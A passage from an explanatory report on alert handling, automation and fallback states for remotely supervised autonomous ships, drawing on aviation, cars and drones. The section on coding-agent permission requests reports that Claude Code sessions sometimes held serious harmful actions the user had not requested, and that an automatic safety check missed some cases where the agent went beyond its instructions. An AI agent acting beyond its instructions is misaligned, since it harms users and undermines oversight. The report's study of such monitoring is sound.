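The average wait over all alerts is still 27 minutes, because ranking them doesn't reduce the work. The rule makes the wait much shorter for urgent alerts and slightly longer for the rest, but only as long as few alerts are urgent. If half of them had high priority, those would wait 4.9 minutes and the others 49.

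Most of the remaining 2.8-minute wait is time the operator spends finishing the current alert. If a high-priority alert could interrupt that work, its mean wait would fall to less than ten seconds. But the operator would then have to return to a half-finished task on another ship, where the situation may have changed, so interruption makes sense mainly when a few minutes could decide the outcome.

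Fixed priorities also don't reflect how much time is left. Suppose one ship will have a collision in eight minutes unless the operator spends six minutes preventing it, and another will lose a generator in 20 minutes unless the operator spends three minutes switching to the spare. The operator can wait two minutes before starting on the collision and 17 before starting on the generator, so the collision should come first. A low-priority alert that has waited half an hour may have become the most urgent, so the display should move it up the list as its deadline approaches.

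### Who receives the alert

Two operators can each look after their own ships or share a single queue. If each receives 18 alerts an hour, the mean wait is 27 minutes with separate queues and about 13 with a shared one, because neither operator is ever idle while an alert waits for the other. But an operator who takes the next alert from any ship is more likely to get a ship they know nothing about, and the extra time they need could cancel out the gain. Shared queues suit short questions, such as Waymo's confirmation requests, better than developing traffic situations.

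Some alerts need a specialist. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that Waymo sends police encounters, collisions and towing to its most experienced agents, the Event Response Team. Specialists may give better answers, but a small team runs out of free agents sooner, and a citywide emergency can produce many such cases at once.

Under IMO's MASS Code for autonomous ships, only the workstation of the operator in charge of the task should be able to silence or acknowledge an alert. Other stations may show the alert for information, and every relevant station should show what the operator has done about it. This prevents two people from giving a ship conflicting orders, or from each assuming the other has dealt with the problem.

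Under Section 13.4.2, a workstation that presents alerts from several ships should be able to sort them by ship and delegate alert handling for selected ships to another workstation. In the Gothenburg centre, a bridge operator busy with ship B could then pass the alerts from ships A and C to a colleague, but the concept has only one bridge operator. The code also calls for dedicated operators to be able to take control of a ship during an emergency alarm until the emergency is over. A centre that relies on either provision needs a second qualified person available.

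The operator should delegate alerts before becoming overloaded, because the colleague needs time to learn about the ships. The code requires enough time for this when command of a ship changes hands, and handing over alerts calls for similar care. The section doesn't specify when the transfer takes effect. It would be safest for alerts to keep sounding at the first workstation until the second operator accepts them.

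Software could decide where to send each alert by estimating how busy people are. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for cyber-security alerts on a submarine. The software estimates the crew's load from data the submarine already records. For example, it treats more than 15 nearby vessels, or at least three manoeuvres in the past hour, as high load. It then logs a finding, prompts the operator to check one step or the whole analysis, or escalates the finding to experts ashore if a communication link is available.

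A busy operator receives fewer low-value alerts under this scheme. When the estimated exposure to cyber-attack is high, the threshold for alerting is lower, however busy the crew are. Conklin and colleagues estimate exposure separately from workload because the crew may be busiest when an attack would do the most damage. Heavy traffic in the Kattegat creates the same problem, since it occupies the operator and makes collisions more likely, so a busy operator should still receive every collision alarm.

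The design is untested, and Conklin and colleagues present its central claim as a hypothesis: that such data can predict how well people review alerts. Routing by load also depends on somebody having time to spare. During the San Francisco outage, better routing might have put emergency calls ahead of routine confirmations, but it could not have made more agents available.

### One problem on several ships

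Under section 13.4.4 of the MASS Code, abnormal situations and conditions "concerning more than one MASS should be classified as alarms". This is sensible because a condition that appears on several ships may have a common cause, which could soon produce more alerts than one operator can handle. An early alarm gives the centre time to call in staff or slow the ships down.

The provision conflicts with the principle that the system should minimise alerts, especially those with high priority. Suppose light fog slightly shortens the camera range of all three ships. On one ship this might justify a caution, the lowest of the four maritime priorities. Read literally, section 13.4.4 turns the caution into an alarm as soon as a second ship is affected, although neither ship is in more danger than before. If each ship raised its own alarm, the operator would get three alarms for the same fog. The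 more often this happened, the longer truly urgent alarms would wait.

A centre can reduce the conflict by raising one alarm for the shared condition and listing the affected ships below it, each with its original priority. This also follows the code's principle of one alert per situation. The alarm might read "Ships A, B and C: Camera range falling. Fog likely on the whole route." The operator could then make one decision for all three ships, as Waymo's staff can when they mark a blacked-out region.

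The software still has to determine when several alerts reflect one condition, and timing alone is a poor guide. If three ships each raise two alerts an hour independently, 28% of alerts will be followed within five minutes by one from another ship by chance. The software should therefore raise a group alarm only when the alerts report the same kind of fault or the ships have a known link, such as a shared satellite connection.

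## Automating responses that leave nothing to decide

In the earlier example of a power failure on ship B, the operator received a single alarm that ended with "Start generator 1." The ship was drifting, generator 1 was on standby, and waiting had no advantage. Starting the generator was a self-evident response, an action that any competent operator would take on a given alert. Asking a person to carry out such a response delays it and adds to the operator's workload without adding any judgement.

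The extra load lengthens the wait for every alert because all alerts share one queue. In the earlier queueing example, an operator with eight ships had 16 alerts an hour and a mean wait of 12 minutes. If the ships handled a quarter of those alerts themselves, the rate would fall to 12 an hour and the mean wait to 4.5 minutes. The gain would be smaller if self-evident alerts took less time than the others, as they probably do.

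### A five-part test

Designers can easily mistake the usual response for a self-evident one. Before they let a ship act without asking, they can check five conditions:

1. There is only one correct action.
2. The software detects the condition reliably.
3. The action is cheap or easy to reverse if the alert is false.
4. A person would often respond too late.
5. The operator has no relevant information that the software lacks.

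The table applies them to three responses on the Kattegat ships. The entries are illustrative.

| Condition | Start the standby generator after a power failure | Slow down after losing a sensor | Alter course in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct action | Yes, unless the switchboard has a short circuit | Usually, but a vessel close astern makes it risky | Only in simple encounters |
| Reliable detection | Yes, from voltage and generator speed | Yes if the sensor fails outright, less so if it degrades | Only if the software has classified every vessel nearby |
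| Cheap or reversible | Yes | Yes, it costs a few minutes | Not if the turn creates a new conflict |
| Person often too late | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| No information only the operator has | Yes at sea, but technicians may be at work in port | Usually | No, because other vessels may have called by radio |
| Result | Automate | Automate, and let the operator override | Automate simple encounters, ask about the rest |

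Power management systems on many crewed ships already start a standby generator automatically. Most of the designer's work is handling exceptions. The system should not connect a second generator to a short circuit, and a technician in port needs a switch at the generator that blocks the automatic start. The earlier oil alert still needed a person to choose when to switch generators, but there is no such choice left once generator 2 has failed.

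Slowing down delays the ship only slightly. The ships average 10 knots, so 15 minutes at 6 knots adds six minutes to the crossing. If the ship kept its speed while a busy operator took six minutes to respond, it would cover a nautical mile with a poorer view of its surroundings. Øie and colleagues count moving as slowly as necessary among the safe states a ship might enter. But they also want ships to handle expected failures, meaning those likely more than once a year, without leaving normal operation. If salt blocks a camera's view every week, the ship needs a second camera so that it doesn't have to slow down each time.

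Altering course meets the conditions in some encounters but not others, so designers have to check each situation separately. When a single vessel crosses from starboard in open water, the collision regulations require the ship to give way, and the SAFEMASS concept lets it do so without permission. In the scenario where other vessels block the turn, the ship has several imperfect options, and the operator may learn something useful by calling the other vessels.

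Designers can check the first condition in a simulator by giving the same alert to many operators separately. If 60 operators all choose the same action, up to about 5% of operators could still choose another, by the 3/*n* rule. If anyone chooses differently, the designers should find out why, because that person may have noticed an exception that the software would miss.

### Weighing late responses against unneeded actions

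Few responses clearly pass every part of the test, so a designer has to compare the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is true, *H* the harm if nobody acts in time, and *K* the harm from taking the action when it isn't needed. If the operator must confirm the action first, let *m* be the chance that the operator acts too late on a true alert, and *e* the chance that the operator takes the action on a false one.

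The expected cost of asking is

*pmH* + (1 − *p*)*eK*

An automatic system acts on every alert, so its expected cost is

(1 − *p*)*K*

Automation is better when its cost is lower, which rearranges to

*pmH* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)*K*

The left side is the harm that automation prevents by avoiding late responses. The right side is the harm from unneeded actions that an operator would have stopped. If the operator approves everything, *e* is 1, the right side is zero, and asking the operator only delays the response.

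The inequality assumes that the automatic action always comes in time and always works, that a late response is as bad as none, that an unneeded action is equally bad whoever takes it, and that the operator's time has no value. A designer can relax some of these assumptions. If the automatic action fails on a share *f* of true alerts, *m* becomes *m* − *f*. If each question takes operator time worth *T*, the left side becomes *pmH* + *T*.

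Suppose that 9% of collision alerts are true, as in the earlier example, and that a collision costs 10,000 units. The operator acts too late on 5% of true alerts and takes the unneeded action on 20% of false ones. Automating the response would save an average of 0.09 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 45 units per alert by preventing these late responses. It would also add unneeded actions on the other 80% of false alerts, at an average cost of 0.91 × 0.8 × *K* = 0.728*K* per alert, where *K* is the cost of one unneeded action. Automation is therefore better if *K* is less than about 62 units.

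Suppose also that either slowing down early or turning sharply would prevent the collision. If an unneeded slowdown costs 5 units, the ship should slow down by itself. If an unneeded sharp turn costs 500 units because it may lead to another conflict, the ship should request the operator's approval. If a better detector made half of all alerts true, the limit would rise to 625 units and the ship could also turn by itself. With the original detector and an operator who was late on only 1% of true alerts, the limit would fall to about 12 units, so a well-staffed centre has less reason to automate than an overstretched one.

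Both *m* and *e* depend on workload and trust, so a designer has to measure them under realistic load.

### Consent, veto and reporting afterwards

Automation also comes in degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. For a single response, a designer has three main choices. The software can propose an action and wait for approval (consent), announce the action and carry it out after a short time unless the operator stops it (veto), or act at once and then inform the operator (reporting afterwards).

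The SAFEMASS concept is mostly a veto arrangement, since the operator can override the ship at any stage. Øie and colleagues recommend that the ship always inform the operator of key decisions "in due time" before carrying them out. Porathe's countdown display works similarly.

A veto gives the operator a chance to stop unneeded actions, but also a chance to stop a necessary one by mistake. Suppose the operator in the collision example would veto half of the unneeded actions and 2% of the necessary ones. The expected cost is then

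0.09 × 0.02 × 10,000 + 0.91 × 0.5 × *K* = 18 + 0.455*K*

The table compares this with the other two arrangements.

| Cost of an unneeded action | Consent | Veto | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 46 | 20 | 5 |
| 60 units | 56 | 45 | 55 |
| 500 units | 136 | 246 | 455 |

With these figures, the veto is best only when the loss from an unneeded action is between about 40 and 99 units. Below that range, the ship should act and report, and above it, the ship should request approval before acting.

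The veto only helps if the operator sees the announcement. For someone who is steering ship C, a ten-second countdown on ship B has the same effect as reporting afterwards, except that ship B acts ten seconds later. A longer countdown uses up time that the ship may need. When two vessels are closing at 15 knots, a 30-second countdown brings them an eighth of a nautical mile closer before the ship starts to act.

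### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The clearest success for automatic action comes from fighter aircraft. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. This accident, called controlled flight into terrain, causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A programme manager told the magazine that the US Air Force had tried six manual warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour.

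Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why warnings were not enough. A pilot may be unconscious, misread the warning or fly the wrong recovery. Frequent false alarms also reduce trust. Some pilots ignored the early systems or switched them off.

The replacement, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), takes control when a crash is imminent. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as the takeover approaches. The pilot can override the system, or pull harder than it does.

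The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System ranked three principles in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They therefore put avoiding unnecessary activations ahead of avoiding the ground, and *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also defends this ranking. The order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, which removes its protection.

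To find out which interventions pilots would consider unnecessary, the team had them fly towards terrain and pull out at their own comfort limit. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled out earlier or later than they meant to. They did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, by which point a pilot in control of the situation would already have pulled up. Waiting this long filters out nearly all false alarms and leaves too little time for a person to respond, so *p* and *m* in the inequality are both close to 1.

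Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The company helped develop the system, and counting a save means judging what would otherwise have happened. Some cases leave little doubt, such as one described by Air Combat Command in which a student pilot lost consciousness and was less than four seconds from impact when the aircraft pulled itself up. The count doesn't include unneeded activations, which a designer would need to know to assess the system's drawbacks fully. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would adopt the system too.

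Pilots seem to accept Auto-GCAS. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended most on the absence of false alarms, but also on the recovery being the manoeuvre they had learned in training. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that operational F-16 pilots generally received the system well in the first year of the study. Lyons and colleagues see a risk that pilots who trust it too much will fly more aggressively and use the arrows to judge how low they can go. A remote centre might likewise be tempted to assign more ships to each operator because the ships can save themselves.

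The result carries over best to preventing ships from running aground. A charted shoal stays where it is, like a mountain, and the correct response is to turn away or stop. Avoiding other traffic is harder, even for fighters. A companion system for mid-air collisions chooses among nine manoeuvres, and the aircraft exchange data to coordinate their recovery, because a simple pull-up could cause a collision. Ships in the Kattegat can't count on coordinating this way with every yacht and fishing vessel. A cargo ship also needs minutes to get clear, so it has to commit to a manoeuvre much earlier than a fighter does, while the other vessel may still change course.

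### Permission requests from coding agents

Coding agents provide large-scale evidence of how people respond when software asks for consent. These agents use an AI model to write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automatic check that can review actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%.

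People may approve most requests because most are harmless, rather than because they have stopped paying attention. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of them. Testers also became less careful as requests accumulated, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

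In the inequality, *e* for these testers was about 86%, so their approval gave little protection. The automatic check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers caught only six that the check allowed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Real sessions showed a similar difference. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another model also graded the harm.

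All these figures come from the company that sells the product. The testers were not working on their own projects and might have looked more carefully at a command that could delete their own files. The check also did less well on real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17% of 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and the agent goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks.

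Users did exercise judgement when the agent gave them something to weigh. They rejected 39% of its plans for a task, compared with 3% of individual requests. A remote centre could likewise have operators review a ship's route or its plan for a busy crossing and leave the individual steps to software. Operators would then see only a few doubtful requests. The study didn't test people in that position, and they might do much better than people who have to review everything.

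A centre can measure its own *e* by the same method. It can record how often operators refuse a proposed action and occasionally insert a wrong proposal that the ship will not carry out. If operators refuse almost nothing and miss most of the wrong proposals, requiring their consent isn't protecting anyone. A company could run this test on confirmations like those Waymo's cars requested at dark traffic signals, before an emergency multiplies the requests.

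### MCAS and the single false sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX is the strongest case against automatic action. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) recounts that a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board.

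MCAS took its reading from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, lists this as the first safety issue. The second was that MCAS could reset and repeat its command, and the third was how far it could move the tail surface that controls the nose. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), Indonesian investigators concluded that the design and certification "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control".

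MCAS would have failed at least two parts of the five-part test. Its detection was unreliable because nothing checked the sensor, and its action was hard to reverse because it kept repeating. The pilots' attempts to bring the nose back up indicated that the command was wrong, but MCAS did not treat them as evidence of an error.

The accident also exposes a weakness in the inequality, because *K* depends on how well people recover from an unneeded action. Boeing's hazard assessment had rated an MCAS malfunction "major", which is less severe than catastrophic. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* reports that they had inadequate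 documentation and faced several alerts at once. An unneeded action that had been rated less than catastrophic therefore did as much harm as the accidents that automation is supposed to prevent.

A remote operator would probably recover more slowly than a pilot, and may have a poor link. When estimating *K*, a designer should assume that nobody corrects the action for several minutes. If the result is still tolerable, the action is a reasonable candidate for automation.

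Boeing's corrected software compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. The same limits suit a ship. Before slowing down for a lost radar, ship B could check that the radar picture is missing and that the radar has also signalled a fault. If the operator restored the speed, the ship should not slow down again for the same fault without the operator's approval.

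### Losing practice and losing track

A second objection is that operators lose skills they no longer use. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result. An operator who has never restarted a ship's power may have to do it when the automatic start fails.

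This is a serious problem, but asking for consent hardly solves it, because pressing "approve" gives an operator little practice in restoring power. Real power failures are too rare to provide much either. If each of the three ships loses power once a year and ten operators share the shifts, each operator deals with a power failure about once every three years. Øie and colleagues recommend simulator training in how to respond when automation fails, and taking manual control at scheduled intervals during normal operations. Both offer more practice than real emergencies would, and both can be done when the centre has enough staff.

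The objection is stronger for skills that operators use every day. If software handled every simple encounter with another vessel, operators would see only the difficult ones and might lose their sense of how traffic normally behaves. A centre could have them steer through some simple encounters by hand, even though the software would handle them equally well.

A third objection is that automatic actions can leave operators with a false idea of a system's condition. Suppose ship B starts generator 1 by itself and nobody finds out. The lights are on and the ship is moving at its usual speed, but it no longer has a spare generator. An operator who believes it has one may send it into a narrow channel where a second failure would put it aground.

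The ship should report any automatic action that changes what the operator can safely do next. The report might read: "Ship B: Generator 2 shut down at 14:20, low oil pressure. Generator 1 started, power restored. No spare generator. Decide whether to continue." Generator 1 could start without the operator's decision, but the operator must decide whether to continue the voyage without a spare. The report can have a lower priority than the original alarm because the ship is no longer drifting.

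If every automatic action produced an alert, operators would be nearly as busy as before. Actions that leave nothing to decide need only a log entry. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a concept for air traffic management, suggests timing reports about the automation to suit the situation while keeping their level of detail constant, so that people know what to expect. A remote centre could hold a routine report until the operator has finished with another ship, but always give the action, the reason and the result in the same order.

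Repeated automatic actions can hide a growing fault. A bilge pump that starts by itself keeps the water level normal while a leak gets worse, so the level alarm does not sound. The ship should count the starts and alert the engine operator if the pump runs much more often than usual. Otherwise, the first alert may come only when the leak exceeds the pump's capacity, leaving little time to respond.

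## When nobody responds: escalation and the automatic safe state

Some alerts need a decision from an operator who doesn't respond. The operator may distrust the alarm, be busy with another vehicle or have collapsed at the desk. The software usually can't detect the reason, so designers have to decide in advance how long the vehicle should wait, whom the system should call next, and what the vehicle should do when time runs out.

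### How long a vehicle can wait

The limit depends on how soon the harm will occur and how much of that time the vehicle needs for itself:

operator's window = time to hazard − detection and link delay − time for the vehicle's own manoeuvre

Suppose ship B will collide with another vessel in 12 minutes. Its software needs 20 seconds to confirm the danger, and the link needs up to 10 seconds to carry the alert ashore and the command back. If the ship's own avoidance manoeuvre takes five minutes, the operator has 12 − 0.5 − 5 = 6.5 minutes to respond. If no command has arrived by then, the ship has to start the manoeuvre itself.

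The table applies the formula to four invented cases.

| Situation | Time to hazard | Delay | Vehicle's own manoeuvre | Operator's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course, detected early | 12 min | 0.5 min | 5 min | 6.5 min |
| Collision course, detected late | 6 min | 0.5 min | 5 min | 0.5 min |
| Ship drifting at one knot towards a shoal one nautical mile away | 60 min | 0.5 min | 10 min, to anchor | 49.5 min |
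| Pedestrian in front of a car | 5 s | 0.5 s | 3 s | 1.5 s |

In the second and fourth cases, a remote operator could not understand the situation in time, so the vehicle should act at once and report afterwards.

If the ship overestimates the time to hazard, the operator's window shrinks by the full amount of the error. At a closing speed of 15 knots, a vessel three nautical miles away is 12 minutes from collision. If the true closing speed is 20 knots, the collision is nine minutes away and the window falls from 6.5 minutes to 3.5, so a 25% error in the time to hazard removes almost half the window. The ship should therefore keep recalculating the deadline and subtract a margin for uncertainty.

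The operator may also prefer a slower manoeuvre than the ship's own. If it takes seven minutes to work, the operator has to choose it within 4.5 minutes, after which only the ship's manoeuvre remains. A good display would show both deadlines.

IMO asks for "ample time and sufficient information" for operators to assume control, without specifying a number of minutes. A designer can use the window to check whether the time is ample. If operators need four minutes to understand a traffic conflict and act, a 6.5-minute window lets them start up to 2.5 minutes after the alert. In the earlier queueing example, where the operator handled alerts in order of arrival, 17% of alerts would wait more than 2.5 minutes with three ships, 43% with six and 68% with eight. The automatic manoeuvre would then happen regularly even if the operator never missed an alarm. Handling urgent alerts first would reduce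 these shares, but a company that adds ships is also accepting more frequent automatic manoeuvres.

### Why acknowledgement should not stop the clock

Acknowledging an alarm shows only that someone pressed a button. The crews of *Viking Sky* and *Deepwater Horizon* both acknowledged alarms without dealing with the danger behind them. If acknowledgement had cancelled an automatic response in either case, a crew that had not grasped the danger would have lost that protection.

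A system can avoid this by running two timers. The first checks whether anyone is there and stops when the operator acknowledges the alert. The second runs until the hazard is due and stops early only if the operator sets a new waypoint, takes manual control or explicitly approves the ship's plan, or if the danger passes. A new waypoint should stop the second timer only if the software calculates that the new course avoids the collision.

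The hardest case is when an operator takes manual control, which disables the ship's own manoeuvre, and then does nothing. The ship could keep calculating the time to collision and warn the operator again. Taking control back may undo the manoeuvre of an operator who has spotted the ship's mistake, but without it there is no backup if the operator has fainted. One compromise is for the ship to take control back only after the operator has made no input for a set time and has not answered a direct question.

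Acknowledgement matters even less under a veto arrangement, which DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* calls supervised autonomy. The ship carries out its plan unless a supervisor vetoes it. Because the supervisor may not be there, the plan has to be acceptable without a review.

### Who gets the alert next

The system has time to call a second person before the deadline if it does so early. The table shows a possible sequence for the 6.5-minute window.

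| Time since alert arrived | Time to collision | What happens if nobody has acted |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 11:30 | Alarm sounds at the bridge operator's workstation |
| 0:30 | 11:00 | If nobody has acknowledged it, the alarm also sounds at the engine operator's workstation and on the bridge operator's portable alarm |
| 2:00 | 9:30 | System calls a backup bridge operator |
| 5:30 | 6:00 | Final warning that the ship will turn in one minute |
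| 6:30 | 5:00 | Ship starts its own manoeuvre |

The same calculation sets the timing of the third step. A backup operator who also needs four minutes has to get the call by 2:30, so the system can't wait until the first operator has clearly failed to respond. If the first operator has already opened ship B's radar picture and started working, the system could postpone the call, but it should not postpone the final deadline.

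Øie and colleagues propose measures that would support such a sequence. Operators who leave the room would carry a portable alarm or radio, and off-duty operators would be on call "in relatively close proximity". They also suggest considering whether to train the engine operator to supervise navigation when the bridge operator is absent or busy. An off-duty colleague ten minutes away could take over the other two ships afterwards but can't help within a 6.5-minute window, so the backup for a collision has to be someone already in the building.

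The MASS Code contains one explicit escalation rule of this kind. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a secondary alarm should sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship, though the code doesn't specify how soon. On an unmanned ship, the onboard alarm warns only visitors such as technicians, so the escalation depends on who else is ashore to respond.

### Timings in existing designs

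Conventional ships have long had an alarm for an officer who falls asleep or collapses on watch. IMO's 2002 performance standard for the bridge navigational watch alarm system sets its timings. The officer must show some sign of activity, such as pressing a reset button, at an interval of three to 12 minutes, chosen on each ship. If the officer doesn't, a light flashes. After 15 seconds an alarm sounds on the bridge, and 15 seconds later another sounds for the backup officer or the master. If nobody resets the system within another 90 seconds, it alerts other crew members. Larger ships may extend this last delay to three minutes to give the backup time to reach the bridge.

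With a 12-minute interval and the standard steps, 14 minutes can pass between the officer's last sign of activity and the alarm to the crew. That is longer than the whole collision example. The watch alarm checks whether someone is present, and it can't replace a deadline tied to a particular danger. Øie and colleagues want a similar alarm with motion sensors in the shore centre but give no timings. A motion sensor would detect a collapsed operator but miss one who is moving about while absorbed in ship C.

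Escalation in cars happens on a much shorter timescale. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver sits ready to take over. When such a system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to resume control. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the regulation requires a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start immediately if there is a severe failure.

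At the maximum permitted speed of 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at the regulation's usual limit of 4 metres per second squared then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The system therefore needs to detect a situation it cannot handle about half a kilometre before reaching it. Ten seconds may be enough for a driver who is already in the seat and can look up at the road, but a remote operator who has to switch vehicles would need longer.

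When the radio link fails and nobody can respond, many small drones wait a few seconds (three on several DJI models), climb to a preset height, fly back to their starting point and land. The wait only filters out brief dropouts, like the delay timers for alarms. It is not an operator's window, since no command could reach the drone.

A ship can detect a dead link or a power cut ashore by listening for a regular signal from the centre. But if the computers keep sending that signal while the only operator lies unconscious, the ship has no sign of trouble. A centre therefore needs to check that its operators can respond, as well as that its equipment works.

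| Design | What starts it | Whom it calls | Wait | Automatic action at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge watch alarm | No sign of activity for 3 to 12 minutes | Officer, then backup or master, then other crew | 2 minutes from the first light to the last stage | None |
| UN Regulation 157 | System reaches its limits | Driver | Usually at least 10 seconds | Controlled stop |
| Small drone's lost-link routine | Radio link fails | Nobody | A few seconds | Return and land |
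| MASS Code fallback | Ship can't stay within its approved limits | Remote operators and any crew | Not specified | Predefined fallback state |

The last step of the bridge watch alarm is to call more people, because a crewed ship always has others aboard. With an unmanned ship, there may be nobody left to call, so the last step has to be an automatic action.

UN rules for fully driverless cars have moved away from fixed timings. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulation for these cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured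 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

This approach suits remote supervision in one respect, because no single number of seconds fits both a motorway and a car park. It also makes the manufacturer's assumptions about people more important. A company that claims its remote staff will respond within a minute should have to support this with data from its worst days, including days when many cars need help at once.

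### Fallback states in the IMO code

The MASS Code defines a fallback state in terms of the ship's operational envelope, which describes what the ship can do and under which conditions. If the ship can't stay within the envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state. A single fault doesn't necessarily trigger a fallback state. If ship B loses one of its four cameras but can still sail safely within its envelope, it is only in a degraded state.

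The fallback response covers how the ship enters the fallback state, stays there safely and recovers from it. The company has to define each step beforehand in a form it can test. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. If all of these fail, contingency plans apply.

Three of the alerts listed in the code mark stages in this process: the ship has recognised that it needs a fallback state, has entered one, or cannot enter one. The last is the most urgent because the automatic protection has failed. The ship is then outside the envelope and not in a fallback state, which the code calls an unsafe state. This alert should go to the front of the operator's queue, with advice on warning nearby ships and calling a tug.

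Øie and colleagues use the term minimum risk condition for the same idea and give more practical detail. Their ten examples include:

- moving as slowly as possible or necessary;
- sailing to a safe location with reduced capabilities;
- going to the next waypoint and stopping there;
- holding position;
- dropping an emergency anchor;
- controlled beaching, which means deliberately running the ship aground.

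The last example shows how relative the word "safe" is. Beaching a ship is sensible only when the alternatives are worse.

They recommend defining such a state for every critical failure or outside event that could escalate to an unacceptable result, and ranking the states so that the ship tries the next one if the first fails. In congested waters, they expect at least two to be available at all times during normal operation. The last resort should normally be sustainable indefinitely, and it should not depend solely on an operator's actions. Holding position with the engines doesn't qualify, since the fuel eventually runs out. Anchoring might qualify if the water is shallow enough and the anchor holds.

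### Where stopping is dangerous

A fallback state reduces risk compared with continuing but does not remove it, and the size of the reduction depends on where the vehicle is. For cars, Regulation 157 allows automated driving above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during its minimum risk manoeuvre, which gives it a chance to leave fast traffic. The car may change lanes only if this reduces the risk, and normally not in the first three seconds. If the hard shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop partly across the lane marking.

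A car that stops in a city may endanger other people even if its passengers are safe. During the San Francisco power cut, a stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance. The car's safety case would have to include the risk to the patient in that ambulance, who was out of range of its sensors before it stopped.

A ship can't just stop, because wind and current keep moving it. It needs propulsion to hold position, and the propulsion may be what failed. *Viking Sky* dropped both anchors after its blackout and still drifted towards the shore. IMO therefore asks for enough electrical power to maintain fallback states and for anchors that work automatically or by remote command in those states. A designer also has to check that the fault that triggers a fallback state won't also disable its power supply.

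A drone's automatic return to its launch point can also be unsafe. A preset height that clears the trees at the launch site may be too low for a building on the way back. If the operator launched the drone from a boat, the launch point may now be open water.

How long the vehicle stays in the safe state matters as much as the risk per hour. Suppose drifting in a quiet area is half as risky per hour as sailing on without supervision. If port is one hour away and the repair will take four hours, drifting carries twice the total risk, so sailing on slowly to port would be the better fallback, provided the fault hasn't affected the ship's ability to navigate.

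GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in part of one table in the new UN rules for driverless cars. "Mitigated" is the more accurate word for a car stopped in a live lane, because it means only that the risk has been reduced, not that it is as low as possible.

### Stopping a whole fleet

Øie and colleagues extend the idea from one ship to all three. The ships would enter a minimum risk condition if they lost the communication link or if the control centre became unavailable, for example in a blackout. Staff could also order this from outside the centre, using a backup workstation or a portable device. The detailed list of measures includes an emergency stop button that sends the whole fleet into this condition, but only as something designers should consider.

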